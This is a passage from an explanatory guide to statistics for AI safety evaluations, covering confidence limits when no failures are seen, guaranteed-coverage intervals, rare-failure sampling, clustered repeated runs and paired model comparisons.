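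For the average of a few hundred safety scores, the percentile bootstrap offers little benefit. Arawjo's simulations showed no advantage over the t interval, and for pass/fail scores the percentile bootstrap works well only if imaginary results are added to the data. BCa performs about as well as logit-t on Dataset B's population but takes thousands of resamples. Bootstrap-t and Hall's method protect better against overstating safety, but the lower ends of their intervals can be erratic or missing when only a few scores are imperfect.

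The bootstrap is more useful when a test has many imperfect scores, or when the result isn't a simple average, such as an F1 score, a ratio of two failure rates or the output of a complicated weighting scheme. Standard errors for these are hard to derive, but evaluators can repeat the whole calculation on each resample, drawing whole groups if the prompts come in groups. Comparing the bootstrap percentile interval with the t interval also helps check the normal approximation. If the two differ noticeably, skewness still matters at that sample size. Agreement is weaker evidence that the approximation is adequate, because a sample with none of the rare low scores can make both intervals narrow and nearly symmetric.

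## What can be said when no serious failure was observed?

Suppose a model passes all n = 100 prompts in a pass/fail test. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^n, so evaluators can rule out values of q that would make the result very unlikely.

### A clean pass/fail record

Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives a one-sided 95% upper limit for the failure rate:

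upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 100 prompts produces a serious failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95%. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a higher upper limit, 3.62%, because it allows an error probability of 0.025 in the upper tail instead of 0.05. The one-sided limit is enough for a claim about the maximum failure rate, provided that evaluators chose it before they saw the results.

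When q is small, log(1 − q) is close to −q, so nq is close to −log 0.05, or 2.996. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the formal result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful output.

The table gives the number of trials needed to support three claims with 95% confidence.

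| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A model has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing such a test. Even if its true failure rate is half the claimed rate, it will usually fail at least once. Claude Haiku 5.5's 300 safe responses to harmful election requests are barely enough to support a failure rate below 1%, if the requests are independent.

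Kaur calculates that observing no failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. This result is weak evidence about much rarer failures. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would still show no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would be only 1.3 times as likely to show none.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Without some assumption that links test prompts to real queries, a test with no serious failures gives no upper limit for failures in ordinary use. Kaur adds that ordinary queries don't represent deliberate attacks, which the test prompts may resemble more closely.

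### Uniform and Jeffreys priors

A Bayesian limit also depends on the prior, the distribution of failure rates that evaluators assume before the test. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit after n clean prompts is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is the same as the exact limit for n + 1 clean prompts. After 100 clean prompts, the upper limit is 2.92% with the uniform prior and 1.90% with the Jeffreys prior.

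The Jeffreys limit is lower because, before any testing, its prior assigns a 6.4% probability to failure rates below 1%, compared with 1% for the uniform prior. After 100 prompts with no serious failure, these probabilities rise to about 84% and 64%.

Running more prompts without a serious failure lowers both limits but barely changes their ratio, because they remain close to 1.92/n and 3/n. Like the two-sided Jeffreys interval, the one-sided Jeffreys limit can overstate safety too often. If the true failure rate is just above 1.90%, the limit falls below it in about 15% of samples of 100 prompts, instead of the intended 5%.

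### A graded sample without its worst scores

When every pass/fail result is a pass, the estimated standard error is zero, so evaluators can see that it is useless. The same problem can be harder to notice with graded scores, because the estimate may not be zero. Suppose a response scores 1 with probability 0.90, 0.98 with probability 0.09 and 0 with probability 0.01. The true mean is 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.98, or 0.9882.

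A sample of 50 contains no zeros with probability 0.99^50, or 60.5%. A typical sample without zeros has 45 scores of 1 and five of 0.98. Its mean is 0.998, and its logit-t interval runs from 0.9953 to 0.9992, entirely above the true mean. The Clopper-Pearson fallback again does not apply, because the scores vary slightly.

Adding up the probabilities of all possible samples gives the interval's coverage.

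| Zeros in the sample | Share of samples | Position of the logit-t interval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and every score is 1 | 0.5% | Fallback contains the true mean |
| None, with some scores of 0.98 | 60.0% | Wholly above |
| One | 30.6% | Contains the true mean |
| Two | 7.6% | Contains the true mean in 99% of these samples |
| Three or more | 1.4% | Wholly below |

Coverage is 0.5% + 30.6% + 7.5%, or about 39%. Nearly all the misses overstate safety.

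Another transformation can't fix this, because the scores don't contain the missing information. A second population could have the same ratio of 1s to 0.98s but no zeros, and so a mean of 0.9982. Samples from the first population that contain no zeros look exactly like samples from the second. For such a sample, a method that uses only the scores must produce the same interval for either population, whatever scale it uses.

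This also limits how narrow a reliable interval can be. If a method's intervals exclude 0.9882, the true mean of the first population, in a fraction r of samples from the second, they will miss that mean in at least 0.605r of samples from the first. For 95% coverage, r can be at most 0.05/0.605, or 8.3%. So a reliable interval must usually include 0.9882 even for samples from the second population, where no response scores below 0.98.

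*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning under safety limits, makes the same comparison for samples whose values are all equal and concludes that a valid confidence bound must still have positive width.

### The result of Bahadur and Savage

If scores had no lower limit, a sample with no serious failures couldn't put a lower bound on the mean. For example, if one response in 10,000 scored −1,000, the mean would fall by about 0.1, but 99.5% of samples of 50 responses wouldn't include such a score. Even rarer and worse responses could lower the mean by any amount and would appear in even fewer samples.

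Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this argument into a theorem. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists three conditions on the set of possible populations:

- Every population has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of some population in the set.
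- Mixing two populations in the set gives another population in the set.

Under these conditions, a 95% interval with guaranteed coverage is useless, because it must include any number you name at least 95% of the time, whatever the population. Bounding the values on one side isn't always enough to fix this. Chen's notes cover quantities that can't be negative but have no maximum, for which no useful upper confidence limit for the mean exists. Financial losses from an AI system's mistakes could be one such quantity.

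The theorem doesn't apply to safety scores between 0 and 1, because their mean can't be below 0 or above 1, which violates the second condition. Scores of 0 lower the mean by at most the probability that they occur. To lower it by 0.05, they would have to make up at least 5% of responses, and a sample of 50 would then include at least one of them at least 92% of the time.

Guaranteed intervals therefore depend on the worst score evaluators allow. If they extended the scale so that a catastrophic response could score −9, the range of scores would be ten times as wide, and so would an interval based only on that range.

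### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

The simplest guaranteed interval comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

mean ± √(log(2/α)/(2n)),

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. It extends 0.192 on each side of the mean for 50 scores and 0.043 for 1,000. The formula ignores the spread of the scores, so it is very wide when they cluster near 1.

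Empirical Bernstein intervals use the sample variance, s². In the version by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, the distance on each side is

√(2s² log(4/α)/n) + 7 log(4/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The second term allows for extreme scores that the sample missed, and it stays positive even when every score is equal. With 50 scores it is 0.209, more than Hoeffding's whole margin, but with 1,000 it is only 0.010.

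*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds intervals from an imaginary betting game. To test a candidate mean m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true mean is higher. After each score x, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(x − m), where the stake λ can depend only on earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Evaluators exclude every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units. For a two-sided interval, they split the starting money between bets that the mean is higher than m and bets that it is lower.

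When every score is perfect, this method gives the exact limit for pass/fail scores. The largest stake that can't put the gambler in debt is 1/m, and each perfect score then multiplies the money by 1/m. After n perfect scores the gambler has m^(−n) units, which is at least 20 when m is at most 0.05^(1/n). However, a single zero would leave a gambler who staked this much with nothing, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping the stake at half or three quarters of the maximum. One version of their method stays valid even if evaluators check the results after every prompt and stop whenever they like.

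A newer alternative is usually narrower. Norbert Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005, and *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) studied the interval but could only conjecture that its coverage was guaranteed. Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in 2026. The lower end takes three steps:

1. Add one imaginary score of 0 to the sample.
2. Give the n + 1 scores random weights that add up to 1, with every combination of weights equally likely, and calculate the weighted average.
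3. Take the 2.5th percentile of this average over all possible weights.

For the upper end, evaluators add an imaginary score of 1 instead and take the 97.5th percentile. With pass/fail scores, the result is the Clopper-Pearson interval. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides a method that calculates the ends in under a millisecond, with packages for Python and R.

The table compares these intervals for Dataset B and for 1,000 scores in the same proportions. Upper limits above 1 are cut off at 1. The betting row uses the single stake that works best in hindsight, and the interval is still valid with this choice according to *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026).

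| Interval | 50 scores | Width | 1,000 scores | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, no guarantee | 0.912 to 1 | 0.088 | 0.948 to 0.968 | 0.020 |
| Hoeffding | 0.766 to 1 | 0.234 | 0.915 to 1 | 0.085 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.682 to 1 | 0.318 | 0.933 to 0.983 | 0.050 |
| Betting | 0.852 to 0.992 | 0.140 | 0.942 to 0.970 | 0.028 |
| Gaffke | 0.870 to 0.988 | 0.118 | 0.946 to 0.967 | 0.021 |

The logit-t interval for Dataset B is 0.879 to 0.986, so in this case Gaffke's guarantee adds almost no width. It also added little in Abraham's comparisons. For scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 and samples of 30, the Gaffke interval had an average width of 0.268, compared with 0.251 for the t interval and 0.323 for betting. For some populations, the t interval's coverage was only 31%.

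The guarantee widens the interval far more when a sample contains no serious failures. For 45 scores of 1 and five of 0.98, the Gaffke interval is 0.927 to 0.9993, about 19 times as wide as the logit-t interval. Most of that width allows for zeros that the sample may have missed. In the population where zeros make up 1% of responses, the Gaffke interval's coverage is 98.6%, compared with 39% for logit-t. If zeros were impossible, the extra width would be unnecessary, but evaluators can't tell from the scores alone whether that is so.

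A better formula wouldn't raise the interval's lower end much. Ming and colleagues prove a limit on any test that is valid for all independent scores with a common mean. This implies that when all the scores are high, a lower end with at most a 2.5% chance of lying above the true mean can't exceed 0.025^(1/n) times the geometric mean of the scores. For this sample, that maximum is 0.927, which is exactly the lower end of the Gaffke interval.

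### Reporting serious failures separately

A mean of 0.998 with an interval down to 0.927 is hard to interpret because it combines frequent small deductions with rare failures that nobody has seen. Evaluators could report the two more clearly as separate results. With a threshold of 0.5 for serious failures, the average score was 0.998 and none of the 50 responses was a serious failure, which gives a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the serious failure rate.

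They can also combine the two parts into a lower limit for the mean. If serious failures make up at most a share u of responses, and the other responses average at least ℓ, the overall mean is at least (1 − u)ℓ. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each part gives a u of 7.1%. The logit-t interval for the other responses gives an ℓ of 0.9953, so the lower limit is about 0.925. This is close to the Gaffke limit, but its coverage isn't guaranteed because the logit-t interval is approximate.

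### Sampling the prompts most likely to fail

More prompts always help, but at 3/n the limit falls slowly. Evaluators can get more from the same budget by testing prompts that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for having chosen them. If P is the probability of a prompt z in the population and Q is its probability in the test, the corrected failure rate is

(1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) · P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ),

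where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose 2% of prompts are hard, and the model fails 5% of those and none of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 0.1%. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.1 percentage points, and 37% of such samples contain no failures. If evaluators instead test 500 hard prompts and 500 others, they can expect 25 failures, and the standard error falls to about 0.02 percentage points.

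This design gives weaker evidence about unanticipated failures than random sampling would. The 500 ordinary prompts produced no failures, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6% for that group, which makes up 98% of the population. If all 1,000 prompts had been drawn at random from the population and produced no failures, the limit would have been 0.3%. Deliberate sampling measures known weaknesses precisely, but evaluators still need many ordinary prompts to set a low upper limit on the rate of unanticipated failures.

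Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for hard prompts in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem, a single fraction appeared in 82% of one model's failures. Their method repeatedly shifts sampling towards inputs that have caused failures, and mixes in some of the original distribution to keep the weights from becoming extreme. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, it matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer model runs. But the method relies on finding failures, and the study left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures. Harmful requests may also be harder to describe with a short list of variables than school problems are.

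Other researchers apply the idea to a model's responses instead of its prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 responses per query usually matched ordinary sampling with 10,000 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure.

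*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often. In one illustration, 1,024 responses contained 124 failures. The method extrapolates to the original model's failure rate, assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly. It uses reweighting only as a check, because reweighting can miss kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

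### Forecasting from the probability of failure

A model that gives a safe response may still have had some chance of giving a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates, for each query, the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful output, even if the sampled response was safe. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p.

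Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that at high values of ψ, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ decreases roughly linearly as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. For the single riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

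These forecasts can go beyond the rule of three because they use more than pass/fail results, but they have no guaranteed coverage. They assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Each line is fitted to only ten scores, so the forecasts are sensitive to which queries were in the test. They also can't predict a kind of failure that appears only in a larger sample.

### Attacks that can tell safe models from unsafe ones

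Another way to learn more from a clean result, Kaur suggests, is to use a test that an unsafe model would probably fail. Suppose a skilled team can provoke harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team gets no harmful output from a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

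The calculation requires both percentages. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the first percentage by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure. The second percentage is harder to measure. Kaur also warns against counting each message as a trial, and counts 100 messages from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply as a single trial.

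## What changes with repeated runs, grouped prompts and paired models?

Most of the intervals so far assume that scores are independent. In many tests the scores aren't independent, because evaluators run each prompt several times, write groups of similar prompts, or give the same prompts to two models.

Suppose 5% of prompts always produce an unsafe response and the rest never do, so the true pass rate is 0.95. Evaluators draw 20 prompts and run each one five times. They have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of drawing none of the bad prompts and recording 100 safe responses out of 100. A Wilson interval for 100 passes in 100 starts at 0.963, above the true rate, so it overstates safety. With 100 different prompts, a perfect score would occur only 0.6% of the time. The extra runs added no information because each one repeated the result of the first.

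If every prompt instead had a 5% chance of failing on each run, 20 prompts run five times would be as informative as 100 different prompts. Real tests usually fall between these extremes.

### How much is a repeated run worth?

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts instead of between runs of the same prompt. It is 1 in the first example and 0 in the second. With n prompts and m runs of each, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for nm independent scores by a factor called the design effect:

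design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing nm by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would be equally informative.

Suppose Dataset A's 100 responses came from 20 prompts run five times, and one prompt produced both failures. That prompt has an average of 0.6 and the other 19 have an average of 1. The variance of the 20 averages is 0.008, and the average variance among runs of the same prompt is 0.015. The usual estimate of ρ is

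(5 × 0.008 − 0.015)/(5 × 0.008 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.25.

The design effect is 2 and the effective sample size is 50. If the two failures had come from different prompts, the estimate of ρ would have been about −0.01 and the effective sample size about 100. When scores are near the maximum, two failures that fall on the same prompt by chance can therefore halve the estimated effective sample size.

Published estimates of ρ are often high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values between 0.59 and 0.95 for language models on a coding benchmark. At those values, 20 prompts run five times each are worth only 21 to 30 independent scores. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Evaluators can't get the equivalent of more than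 1/ρ independent scores from a prompt, however many times they run it.

These figures may not apply to safety tests. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that ρ depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty and how consistently the model behaves, so the same model can have different values of ρ on different tests.

Repeated runs still help when a model is inconsistent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller of Anthropic considers a pass/fail test whose questions have true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per question reduce the variance of the mean by a third and four by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, just to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, each question in a similar true/false example always passes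 or always fails, and the variance between questions triples.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller's 2024 paper is the usual starting point for handling grouped prompts in language model evaluations. A group might be several questions about one passage, translations of one request, or repeated runs of one prompt. The clustered standard error is

√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)),

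where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the total number of scores, s_ic is score i in group c, and s̄ is the overall mean. The triple sum adds up the products for every pair of scores in the same group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, most products are positive and the standard error increases.

Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on the reading test DROP, 1.88 on MGSM (which translates each maths problem into many languages) and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. The design effects, which are the squares of these ratios, are about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements the method for evaluators, and according to its documentation, every routine is decades old.

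When both failures fall on one of the 20 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0195, compared with 0.014 when all 100 responses count as independent. Multiplying by √(20/19), a common correction for a small number of groups, gives 0.020, which is also the ordinary standard error of the 20 prompt averages. When all groups have the same size, evaluators can average each group and treat the averages as graded scores.

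The delta method carries this standard error to the logit scale. With G groups, the interval is

log(m/(1 − m)) ± t · SE_clustered/(m(1 − m)),

where m is the overall mean and t is the multiplier for G − 1 degrees of freedom. Miller uses 1.96, but with 20 groups the multiplier is 2.09. The interval on the logit scale is 3.892 ± 2.136, which converts to 0.853 to 0.998, about twice as wide as for 100 independent responses.

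The clustered standard error can be a poor estimate when there are few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation of clustered pass/fail questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Near the ceiling, the clustered standard error also depends on a handful of failures. The Gaffke interval avoids this problem if the groups are independent. For the same 20 averages, it runs from 0.811 to 0.9995.

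### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for grouped data

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each neighbourhood. In 1998, Edward Korn and Barry Graubard proposed replacing the sample size in the standard formulas with an effective one. Anglin gives a version that also allows for a small number of groups:

n* = [p̂(1 − p̂)/SE_clustered²] × (1.96/t)².

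In the example, this is 49 (0.0196/0.0004) multiplied by (1.96/2.09)², or about 43. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the documentation for a widely used survey program, uses a t multiplier in the numerator instead of 1.96, which gives 44. Evaluators then use n* as the number of prompts and p̂n* as the number of passes. Neither is a whole number, but the Clopper-Pearson formula still works because it takes its limits from beta distributions.

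| Interval | 100 independent responses | 20 prompts run five times |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.924 to 0.995 | 0.853 to 0.998 |
| Wilson | 0.930 to 0.994 | 0.884 to 0.997 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.930 to 0.998 | 0.882 to 0.9997 |

*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* shows that the logit and Wilson intervals become equivalent in large samples of this kind. The result assumes that the true rate stays fixed while the effective sample size grows. With an effective sample size of 43 and a pass rate of 0.98, the effective number of failures is less than one, and the lower limits of the two intervals still differ by 0.03.

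The R documentation for *svyciprop*, a function that calculates these intervals, states that all the function's methods have too little coverage when the true rate is close enough to 0 or 1. The logit and adjusted Clopper-Pearson methods do noticeably better than the arcsine and Wald methods. At a less extreme true rate of 0.9, Anglin's adjusted Agresti-Coull interval had 94.7% coverage with 20 people and about 30 texts from each. Clopper-Pearson also loses its coverage guarantee when it uses n*, because n* is an estimate.

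None of the methods on the R page works for a perfect score, because p̂(1 − p̂) and the clustered standard error are both zero. Evaluators can instead count each prompt once. If 20 prompts pass all five runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval for 20 passes in 20 starts at 0.832, compared with 0.964 for 100 passes in 100. The 0.832 bound is valid for any ρ, because the chance that a prompt passes every run can't exceed its average pass rate.

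Grouping matters in Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1 against hidden instructions, in which all ten attacks failed in each of 110 browser scenarios. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.27%. Treating each scenario as a single observation raises the limit to 2.7%.

### A computer-use test with several levels

Some tests have more than two levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a May 2026 study by Meta researchers, introduces DigiWorld, which tests AI agents in 15 mobile apps. Each app has scenarios, such as sending money to someone. Each scenario has many configurations, which vary details such as the amount, account data, colour theme and starting screen. The agent attempts each configuration one or more times.

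The study first simulated intervals for the success rate in a single configuration, drawing each true rate from a Jeffreys distribution updated on real results. With three runs, the Wald interval covered the true rate only about 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval covered it about 95%. With true rates drawn this way, all three runs agree in 74% of configurations. The Wald interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage can't exceed 26%.

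The exact figure depends on this assumption. About 68% of the real configurations had a success rate of 0% and about 32% had a rate of 100%, so almost none had mixed results. The simulation would produce mixed results 26% of the time. If an agent really always fails or always succeeds in a configuration, a zero-width interval is correct.

A second simulation tested intervals for the average over the whole suite. It had 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. The researchers used a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples scenarios within each app, then configurations within each scenario, then runs within each configuration. They simulated 200 experiments and compared the full method with versions that skipped some levels.

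| Levels resampled | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Scenarios matter so much because their success rates differ widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 within an app. With 120 scenarios, these differences alone give the overall average a standard error of 0.25/√120, or 0.023. Variation between runs contributes only about 0.004, because there are 9,720 runs.

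When scenarios differed less, with a standard deviation of 0.08, resampling only the runs gave 60% coverage and the full method gave 100%. The full method's interval was five times as wide, so the method can be too conservative. It also treats the 15 apps as fixed, so its intervals don't apply to other apps.

The researchers then compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3 Pro app by app. They measured expected regret, which is the chance of choosing the worse model multiplied by the gap between the two. The hierarchical bootstrap reduced total regret from 9.8% to 6.0%, because Wald intervals showed a significant difference in three apps where the bootstrap showed none.

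The simulated apps had success rates between 0.16 and 0.62, so the 95% coverage may not hold for rates near 1. The hierarchical bootstrap, like the simpler ones, gives a zero-width interval when the sample contains no failures.

Adding tasks can't make up for too little variety at a higher level, such as too few scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how well agent benchmarks rank models when the scaffold also varies. Most of the benchmarks they analysed had only two or three scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

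### Mixed-effects logistic models

Another approach is to model the differences between prompts directly. A mixed-effects logistic model gives prompt i the pass rate p_i, where

logit(p_i) = β + u_i.

Here β is the overall level and u_i is prompt i's deviation from it. The deviations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) applies such models to AI benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, an AI model's performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. Enough repeated runs can determine benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain because the test contains only some of the possible questions.

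Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. According to *New Report*, a summary on NIST's website, well-specified mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages but narrower intervals, though they require more assumptions. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about tables and one with logic questions. Their answers were more consistent on the table task, but their scores varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help less on that task.

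As in meta-analysis, converting β back gives the pass rate of the typical prompt, the one with u = 0, and not the average. Suppose β is 4.595 and σ is 2. The typical prompt has a pass rate of 0.99. The average is

∫ [1/(1 + e^−(β+u))] f(u) du,

where f is the normal density of u. This is 0.956, so the average failure rate is 4.4%, more than four times that of the typical prompt. A very hard prompt can fail far more often than the typical one, whereas a very easy prompt can improve on it by at most one percentage point.

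Medical researchers make the same mistake when they predict risks for patients at new hospitals. In *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) show that setting u to zero gives predictions that are too extreme, and that integrating over u corrects them. They also test a shortcut by Scott Zeger and colleagues, which divides β by √(1 + 0.346σ²) before converting it back. In the example above, the shortcut gives 0.951, close to the exact 0.956.

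To get an interval, evaluators can repeat the integral for many plausible pairs of β and σ, such as draws from a Bayesian model, and take the middle 95% of the results. When scores are near the maximum, the interval depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution. In the example, the hardest 2.3% of prompts produce about 27% of the failures, and a small test may include none of those prompts.

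The design effect formula also uses a different intraclass correlation from the one such a model gives. Pavlou and colleagues define the model's correlation on the logit scale as σ²/(σ² + π²/3), which is 0.55 in the example. The formula uses ρ on the pass/fail scale, which is 0.22. For five runs, the design effect is therefore 1.9, whereas using 0.55 by mistake would give 3.2.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

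The logit causes a different problem when evaluators compare models. Subtracting one logit from another gives

logit(p_A) − logit(p_B) = log{[p_A/(1 − p_A)]/[p_B/(1 − p_B)]},

the logarithm of an odds ratio. If model A passes 98% of prompts and model B passes 96%, their odds are 49 and 24, and the odds ratio is 2.04. Pass rates of 67% and 50% have nearly the same odds ratio, but differ by 17 percentage points instead of two. An interval for the difference in logits therefore converts to an interval for the odds ratio, and can't by itself give the difference in scores.

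When both models answer the same prompts, evaluators can subtract the scores prompt by prompt and analyse the differences. Arawjo recommends this because it cancels noise that the models share. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half. Miller asks developers to publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation, since readers can't calculate these from two averages.

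For pass/fail scores, only prompts on which the models disagree affect the difference. Let b be the number that only A passes and c the number that only B passes, out of n. In 2012, Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed adding one to each count and two to n:

x = (b + 1)/(n + 2), y = (c + 1)/(n + 2),

x − y ± 1.96 √([x + y − (x − y)²]/(n + 2)).

Suppose A passes 98 of 100 prompts and B passes 94, with b = 5 prompts passed only by A and c = 1 passed only by B. The Bonett-Price interval for the difference is −0.015 to 0.093, while the paired Wald interval is −0.007 to 0.087. If the models agree on all 100 prompts, the Wald interval has zero width, but the Bonett-Price interval is −0.027 to 0.027.

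The Bonett-Price interval can be very conservative when scores are near the maximum. If model A never fails and model B fails on 2% of prompts, the difference between them is B's failure rate. With 100 prompts, the paired Wald interval then has 86.6% coverage, the same as for a single model, whereas the Bonett-Price interval has more than 99.9%.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals for paired differences had too little coverage in small samples, and recommended a Bayesian method. Arawjo reports that a published Bayesian method for paired pass/fail scores performs worse with more than about 125 items.

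Differences between graded scores range from −1 to 1. Evaluators can rescale each difference d to (d + 1)/2, calculate a logit-t interval for the mean, and convert each endpoint x back using 2x − 1. Suppose a new model scores 1 on the two prompts where Dataset B has 0 and 0.5, and matches Dataset B on the other 48. The mean difference is 0.03, and the interval is −0.015 to 0.074.

An ordinary t interval for the same differences is −0.015 to 0.075. When two models are similar, their mean difference is near zero, and rescaling moves it to the middle of the scale, where the logit is almost a straight line. The transformation therefore does almost nothing about skewness from a few large differences, though it keeps the interval within the possible range. If all 50 differences are zero, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the models differ on at most 5.8% of prompts, so the mean difference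 is between −0.058 and 0.058.

If the prompts come in groups, the clustered formula applies to the differences in the same way. Evaluators who ran each prompt several times should first average the runs for each model. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses differences between task averages to calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time:

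(t_0.975 + t_0.80) × s/√n.

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of tasks, and the two t values are percentiles of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If a new model scored 1 on every prompt in Dataset B, the differences would have a standard error of 0.0229, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.065. Dataset B's mean is 0.958, so a perfect model could improve on it by only 0.042.
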